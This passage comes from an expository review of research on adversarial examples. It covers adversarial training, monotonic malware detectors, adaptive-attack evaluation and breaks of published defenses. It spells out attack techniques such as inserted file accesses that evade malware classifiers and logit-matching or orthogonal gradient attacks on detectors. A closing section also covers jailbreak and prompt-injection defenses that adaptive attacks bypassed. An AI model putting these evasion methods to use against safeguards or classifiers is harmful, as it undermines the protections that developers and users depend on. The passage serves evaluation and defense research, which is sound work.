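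The dissertation calls randomization the most promising direction for future work, which is hard to reconcile with the ICLR study. Carlini took that sentence word for word from the 2017 detection paper. It directly follows the suggestion that randomness might work if someone could stop adversarial examples from transferring between models. By summer 2018, he and his colleagues had defeated randomized defenses on images, and the dissertation's malware chapter cites their study for the "limited success" of such defenses. He seems not to have updated the older sentence.

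Randomized smoothing later used noise to prove robustness. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, one can prove that no change to the image below a certain L2 distance will alter it, with a small chance of error from sampling.

### Adversarial training

The best result in the study belonged to adversarial training as Madry and colleagues had formulated it. Instead of minimizing the loss ℓ on the training images themselves, their version minimizes it on the worst nearby image:

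minimize over θ: average of [ max ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with no pixel change above ε ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and δ for the change to the image. For each batch of images, an iterative attack searches for the δ that raises the loss most, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images.

Under attack at a distortion of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy, while an undefended network keeps essentially none. Athalye and colleagues' attacks succeeded on many images but did not disprove any claim made by Madry and colleagues, who had already checked for all five warning signs. Cascade adversarial training also performed as claimed, but the claims were much weaker. At half the distortion, it kept about 15% accuracy, compared with more than 70% for Madry and colleagues' method.

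Still, an attacker could fool the best of the nine defenses on more than half of the images with changes that are hard to see. Athalye and colleagues also noted that adversarial training had been difficult to scale to ImageNet, and that training against L-infinity changes gave only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

### A malware classifier that additions cannot fool

For the dissertation's malware classifier, Carlini designed a new network instead of trying to repair an existing one.

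Limiting the size of an attacker's changes isn't useful for malware, because people don't look at a program's code the way they look at a photograph. The attacker can change as much as they like as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini instead limits the kind of change, using an "insertion adversary" that can add harmless behavior to a program but cannot remove or alter anything it already does.

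His data came from 5.3 million queries to VirusTotal, a service that runs suspicious files in a sandbox and checks them with up to 50 antivirus products. He counted a file as malicious if at least five products flagged it. He always trained on older files and tested on newer ones, because mixing them can inflate accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points.

The first classifier uses the paths of the files and registry keys (entries in Windows' settings database) that a program accesses. A recurrent network reads each path one character at a time and scores it, and the classifier averages the scores. It caught 55% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

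Averaging also makes the classifier vulnerable, because an attacker can add file accesses with low scores. Suppose a program makes ten accesses with an average score of +1, where a positive average means malware. If the attacker adds three accesses that score −6 each, the average becomes (10 − 18)/13, or about −0.6, and the classifier labels the program benign. Carlini found low-scoring file paths by starting from the most benign-looking ones in real programs and changing one character at a time to lower the score. With three added accesses, the classifier detected less than 10% of malware, and with ten it detected none. The program only has to open the files for reading, which takes the attacker almost no effort.

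Existing defenses did not help. To test whether choosing a classifier at random would protect the defender, Carlini trained two classifiers on separate halves of the data. Five accesses chosen to fool one classifier also brought the other below 10%. Adversarial training on newly generated paths was too slow because it would have taken over 100 GPU-hours per pass through the data. When the benign paths came from the training data instead, the network learned to ignore those paths and became vulnerable to others.

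The robust classifier scores each path as before, but sorts the scores and keeps only the 20 highest. It passes these to a small network with no negative weights. Carlini proves in two steps that an added access can never lower the final score.

1. If the new access does not score among the top 20, the small network's input stays the same. If it does, it pushes lower scores down the list, and no position ends up with a smaller value than before. For example, if the top three scores are 5, 3 and 1, adding a 4 changes them to 5, 4 and 3.
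2. In each layer, the small network multiplies its inputs by non-negative weights, adds a constant, and sets any negative result to zero. None of these operations can turn larger inputs into a smaller output, so the final score stays the same or rises.

For programs with fewer than 20 accesses, Carlini filled the empty places with −10,000, the lowest score the classifier allows. If he had used zeros, an attacker could have replaced one by adding an access that scores −6.

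With the guarantee, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 55% to 33%. Benign behavior can no longer count in a program's favour, even when the program is benign. Training is also harder, because only 20 of up to 400 accesses affect the output and the rest provide no gradient. Carlini got around this by training the averaging version first and then replacing the average.

### The system-call version

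Carlini also tried to classify programs by their sequence of system calls (requests to the operating system). An ordinary recurrent network detected 42% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, but his attack evaded it every time by inserting an average of 23 calls.

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and updates it after each call. The robust version uses the rule

sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + max( A·sᵢ₋₁ + B·xᵢ + c , 0 )

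where s is the state, x is the call, and every entry of the matrix A is zero or positive. No value in the state can ever fall, and a larger state leads to larger states later on, so an inserted call cannot lower the final score.

The same property makes the network very hard to train, because the state can grow exponentially over a long sequence. On artificial tasks, Carlini solved this by starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them, but he found no good way to shorten real malware. He instead used classical methods to find short patterns of calls typical of malware, then trained the network on those. He tested it only on separating single malware families from benign files, an easier task whose results are not comparable with the 42%. The proof holds, but the experiment does not show that the design works as a general malware detector.

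### Later monotonic detectors

A monotonic classifier is one whose score never falls when features are added. Carlini's advisor had already worked on the idea with other colleagues. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues built a monotonic classifier from decision trees and tested it on over a million programs (*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, 2018). It detected 62% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, about 13% less than an unrestricted classifier. They used only features that are hard to change in at least one direction, and left out sequences of system calls because they could not fit them into this approach.

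Microsoft put this work to use within the year, adding monotonic models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018. It credited Incer and colleagues rather than the dissertation. The models catch less malware overall than ordinary ones, so Microsoft runs both kinds together. It reported that, on about 200,000 devices a month, one monotonic model blocked malware that nothing else caught.

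Microsoft's experience also shows how much a defense depends on correctly judging what attackers can do. Incer and colleagues had assumed that a trusted digital signature was hard for malware to obtain. Microsoft described several malware families, including the ransomware LockerGoga, that carried valid signatures, in many cases because criminals had impersonated real companies. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore signatures.

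A guarantee can also fail if adding to the file lowers any of the features the classifier measures. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give the example of a detector that measures the proportion of each byte value in a program's text. Adding new text lowers the proportion of every byte value the new text does not contain. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed non-negative weights for malware detectors at about the same time as Carlini. But *Mal2GCN* (2021), which describes a later detector of this type, cites studies that evaded a non-negative network by appending data to the file, which the non-negative weights should in theory prevent.

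Gimenez and colleagues also proved a kind of converse, that any detector robust to a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features. But those features could simply be the original detector's score, so the theorem does not provide a way to find a robust detector.

Monotonicity now reduces detection performance somewhat less than it once did. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested detectors on about 225,000 Android apps, with attackers who could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. The strongest attack evaded most ordinary detectors more than 95% of the time, but none of the five attacks ever evaded a monotonic one. Their design, MalSets, keeps only the strongest evidence of each kind, much as Carlini's classifier keeps the highest scores. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed malware and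 false alarms) of 38.4%, against 48.1% for the same design without the monotonic constraint, a relative loss of about 20%. The other monotonic detectors they built, which were based on standard designs, lost 23% to 65%.

All these guarantees cover only additions. Carlini acknowledged that real attackers can also remove or rewrite parts of their malware, but argued that resisting additions is a necessary first step. Eight years later, Herzog and colleagues still list the removal of malicious features as an open problem.

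## How evaluation practice changed after 2018

The ICLR study won a best paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning. The award came with a second talk, which Carlini used to explain how to test a defense. He then published the advice on his website as *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). Within two years, most researchers who proposed a defense were testing it against adaptive attacks, although many of those tests were still too weak.

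### From advice page to checklist

According to the page, researchers should finish specifying their defense, then work out which attack could defeat it and try that attack. Carlini illustrates the point with a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places, which anyone can break by shifting the letters back. A cipher that shifts them by 14 places resists that exact attack but is no safer. He also argues that another defense that stops existing attacks would add nothing, because well over half of the 200 or so defense papers then online already presented one.

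The dissertation called for strong attacks, and the page gave specific settings for them, such as at least 1,000 steps of gradient descent and at least ten random starting points. The page also recommended attacks that use no gradients, and random search to check whether the other attacks had missed anything obvious.

Carlini soon marked the page as out of date and pointed readers to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a longer guide he wrote with eight other researchers. Some of them had designed defenses. Papernot had proposed defensive distillation, Goodfellow had worked on thermometer encoding, and Madry had developed the form of adversarial training that survived the ICLR study.

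The guide's largest addition is the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, nobody can say what would count as breaking a defense. The threat model also limits which attacks count. If defenders claim to resist changes up to an L2 distance of 1.5, an adversarial example beyond that limit does not refute the claim. Defenders may keep some information secret, but only if they can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it. They may therefore hide random numbers generated afresh for each image, but not a fixed vector added to the network's output, because an attacker can find that vector by comparing the actual output with the expected one.

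Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to report a network's accuracy against an attacker who tries every attack on each image. Suppose one attack fools the network on half of the images and a different attack fools it on the other half. The network's accuracy is 50% against each attack alone, but 0% against an attacker who tries both.

The guide also takes back part of the three-step test for detectors. Carlini and Wagner had included the zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against an attacker unaware of them. Other researchers then cited their paper to justify testing only against this attacker. The guide says Carlini and Wagner regret not making their purpose clear, and it discourages such citations.

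The first item on the guide's checklist is a warning against following the list mindlessly. A defense could meet every item and still be useless, and some of the strongest defenses of the time did not meet them all.

### How far the norm spread

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These are rough figures from people who specialize in breaking defenses. For 2017 and 2018 they cite the detection paper and the ICLR study, which covered only about ten defenses each, and they give no source for the 2020 figure. Code also became easier to obtain. The code for all thirteen defenses they examined was public or available on request, compared with three of the ten detectors in 2017.

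The dissertation itself probably contributed little to this change. Carlini's advice page lists three papers as its sources: the one that introduced his attack, the one on detection, and the ICLR study. Researchers had read all three before the dissertation appeared.

### Thirteen adaptive tests that failed

Tramèr and colleagues then broke all thirteen defenses they examined, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. They chose the defenses from three leading conferences to represent different ideas, and reported the results for every one they selected. For twelve of the thirteen, the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked.

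None of the breaks needed a new technique, and the successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had used. Some designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. Others had built attacks with many terms that were hard to optimize together, or had stopped the search after too few steps.

One of the thirteen, called "The Odds are Odd", detects adversarial examples by adding random noise. Its designers, Roth and colleagues, assumed that noise would disturb an adversarial example more than a natural image. For each rival class, the detector takes the lead of the winning class, meaning the difference between their logits, and measures how far that lead drops on average when it adds noise to the image. If the drop is too large, it rejects the image. With made-up numbers, three images might look like this:

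| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Attack that maximizes confidence | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Attack that makes the smallest change | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |

The detector catches both attacks, but for opposite reasons. The first attack produces an abnormally large lead, which can fall a long way. The second stops just past the boundary between two classes, so a little noise pushes the image back across it.

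Roth and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that averaged gradients over many draws of the noise. This made the adversarial examples more resistant to noise, but the attack's objective was still to maximize confidence in the wrong class, so that class's lead over the others remained abnormally large.

Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal. They picked a natural image xₜ from another class and searched for a small change that minimized

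‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖²

where Z stands for the logits. The adversarial example then has the same lead as a typical natural image. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10. Against this attack it fell to 17%, or to 10% for a more elaborate version with ten sources of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise, the detector caught nothing and the classifier was wrong every time.

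Another of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to hide its gradients, two years after the ICLR study described this as a flaw. In each layer, it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image makes the output jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training alone would have achieved.

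### A better attack on detectors

Detectors remained hard to test because an attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector at once. A single constant may not balance the penalties for the two throughout the search, as Carlini had found with the dropout detector. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) called the underlying problem "perturbation waste", meaning that the attack may use up its allowed distortion fooling the detector by a wide margin while the classifier still gives the right answer.

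Their attack works on one system at a time. If the classifier does not yet give the target label, the next step lowers the classifier's loss L. Once it does, the next step lowers the detector's score g. To keep each step from undoing the last, the attack removes the part of the gradient that would affect the other system. A step on the classifier, for example, follows

∇L − ( ∇L · ∇g / ‖∇g‖² ) ∇g

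which is at right angles to the detector's gradient, so a small step hardly changes the detector's score.

One of the four detectors they tested plants "honeypots" in the network during training, which are deliberate weaknesses that attacks find easily and that leave a recognizable pattern in the network's inner layers. The original paper reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. With the same distortion limit and a 5% false positive rate, the new attack succeeded every time, and the detector's designers confirmed that the examples evaded it. On all four detectors, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero and the detector did worse than random guessing.

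### Sabre

In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had honored Carlini's attack paper in 2017, accepted a defense called Sabre. Diallo and Patras designed it to filter noise out of an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. They reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced this result to one line of the test code. The line applied the stand-in trick from the ICLR study, treating the filter as if it did nothing when computing gradients. Sabre's filter already had a usable gradient, and the trick replaced it with a worse one. After Carlini removed the line, accuracy under attack fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

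Diallo and Patras revised the code three times, and Carlini attacked each revision.

- The first revision rounded the pixel values and used a home-made gradient for the rounding step, which pointed away from adversarial examples almost everywhere. With the stand-in trick restored, the attack always succeeded on a CIFAR-10 network that Carlini had trained himself. On MNIST it succeeded only 21% of the time, but rounding alone, without Sabre, would have held attacks to 13%.
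- The second revision rounded values inside the filter, which made the gradient zero. Carlini ignored the rounding during the attack, and accuracy on the designers' own CIFAR-10 network fell to 0%.
- The third revision removed the rounding. The standard attack now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of every step, and accuracy fell to 4%. He says the designers would not check these last examples.

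The reply from Sabre's designers, which Carlini prints in full, shows how the norm of testing against adaptive attacks had lost its meaning. They had described Sabre as robust to adaptive attacks, but took the term to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image. They considered attacks designed against Sabre itself outside their paper's scope.

Reviewers could have spotted the problem without running any code. On a speech dataset, Sabre's accuracy was 83.57% on ordinary recordings and 95.68% under attack. On images, it reportedly kept about 93% accuracy when every pixel could change by 0.5, enough to turn any picture solid grey. Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and it identified both problems, although he had told it which passages to look at.

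### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they examined. The main public ranking of defenses, RobustBench, nevertheless tests them automatically with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. RobustBench excludes some kinds of defense because they stop standard attacks from working. AutoAttack's designers described it as a complement to adaptive attacks, not a substitute.

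In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry for attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255 was a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues. It was trained with 300 million synthetic images and was 93.68% accurate on ordinary images and 73.71% accurate under attack. The runner-up, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same network. AutoAttack, an automatic test, measured its accuracy under attack at 75.28%, which would have put it first, but an attack that used a stand-in gradient for the added operation lowered this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists MeanSparse as the most robust model, using the 75.28% figure.

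Bunzel's analysis also shows that robustness comes with lower accuracy on unmodified images. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, about six points more than the leading robust ones. None of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in this category dates from after 2024.

An AI agent could also automate evaluation by reading a defense's code and writing an attack to fit it, rather than running a fixed set of attacks. To test this, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 working implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeds if it reduces a defense's accuracy to less than half of its normal level. In the first round, the best agent on the published code broke 11 of the 51 defenses. It got 31 to run in the required form and made 22 of those differentiable. A single gradient step worked as an attack on 13,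 and a full iterative attack worked on 11. The agent never found the right fix for a defense with obfuscated gradients. It also failed on every defense written in an old version of the software library TensorFlow, an obstacle unrelated to the defenses' robustness.

In the version published four months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4, the best single model named, broke 30% of the real ones. The models might have seen published breaks of some of these defenses in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper hardly helped. All these models are well over a year old, so the figures understate what agents can do now.

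By 2026, agents were also improving the attacks themselves. *Claudini* (2026) describes an automated research system whose attacks on language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though it mostly improved known ideas rather than inventing new ones.

The claim that evaluation "cannot be automated" was therefore too strong. The narrower claim behind it, that a good test has to fit the defense, still looks right. An agent that reads a defense's code and writes a new attack is fitting the test to the defense without a person's help.

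### Language models

The same problem has returned with language models. Researchers now try to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its developers forbid, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while doing a user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recent defenses against these attacks with adaptive attacks and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

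Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the task is now harder than it was for images. Carlini is one of the paper's four authors. They say that even the "toy" problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and warn that another decade may bring no meaningful progress. They see three main difficulties.

1. The goal is hard to define. An image attack succeeds if the label is wrong and the change is small. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, and attackers can write whatever they like.
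2. Strong attacks are hard to find automatically. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker cannot nudge it slightly along a gradient as with pixels. In the studies they cite, people still found better attacks than programs did.
3. Results are hard to measure. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and this judge can be wrong or open to attack itself. Companies also update their models without notice, so nobody can repeat the experiment.

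They accept that newer models may be harder to attack than older ones on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful output under attack.

Adaptive testing has spread unevenly in research on protecting AI agents. A survey, *Agentic AI Security* (2025), found that most of this work still used only fixed attacks. *RATION* (2026), which proposes a system for controlling what an agent may access, tested its defense against three adaptive attacks and gave the attacker a description of the defense. It also warned that the competing defenses had not faced attacks tailored to them and might be weaker than they looked. In 2018, Carlini had complained that researchers usually did the opposite, comparing their own defense's results under fixed attacks with other defenses' results under adaptive ones.

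There are some signs of progress. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, found that system-level defenses withstood attacks best. These defenses restrict what an agent can do instead of trying to make the model resist attacks. An earlier study using adaptive attacks had covered only prompting, training and filtering defenses.

### Objections to the research program

Critics, including Gilmer and colleagues in 2018, have objected that small distortions are an unrealistic threat because few real attackers need their changes to be invisible. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues conceded that this threat model is "highly limited" but argued that a system which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, who can do more. This argument holds if real attackers can control individual pixels. If they can only put a sticker on a road sign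 or rephrase a message, a weakness to precise pixel changes may not help them. The dissertation's malware chapter avoids the problem by limiting the kind of change instead of its size.

A related objection is that real attackers rarely compute gradients. Few practitioners seem to feel threatened by those who do. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organizations had heard of adversarial examples, but one remark was that the field "looks futuristic". When Sabre's designers said that attacks without gradients were outside their threat model, Carlini replied that anyone able to compute a gradient can also ignore it. His reply shows what a white-box test should include, but not that anyone would bother to attack this way. The 2019 guide gives a better reason to use gradients, which is that they help find the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests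 have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it quickly. This matters for a safety-critical system even if nobody attacks it, but less for a product whose likely attackers will try a few obvious tricks and give up.

The hardest objection to answer is that breaking defenses one at a time does not show anyone how to build a good one. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to teach better testing, and stressed that some of the ideas they broke might still have merit in another form. The breaks did help researchers decide what to drop. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the ICLR study, and later versions now reach nearly 74% at the same distortion limit, though the attacks differ. But the leading network achieved this with a better training recipe and far more data, neither of which came from the broken defenses.
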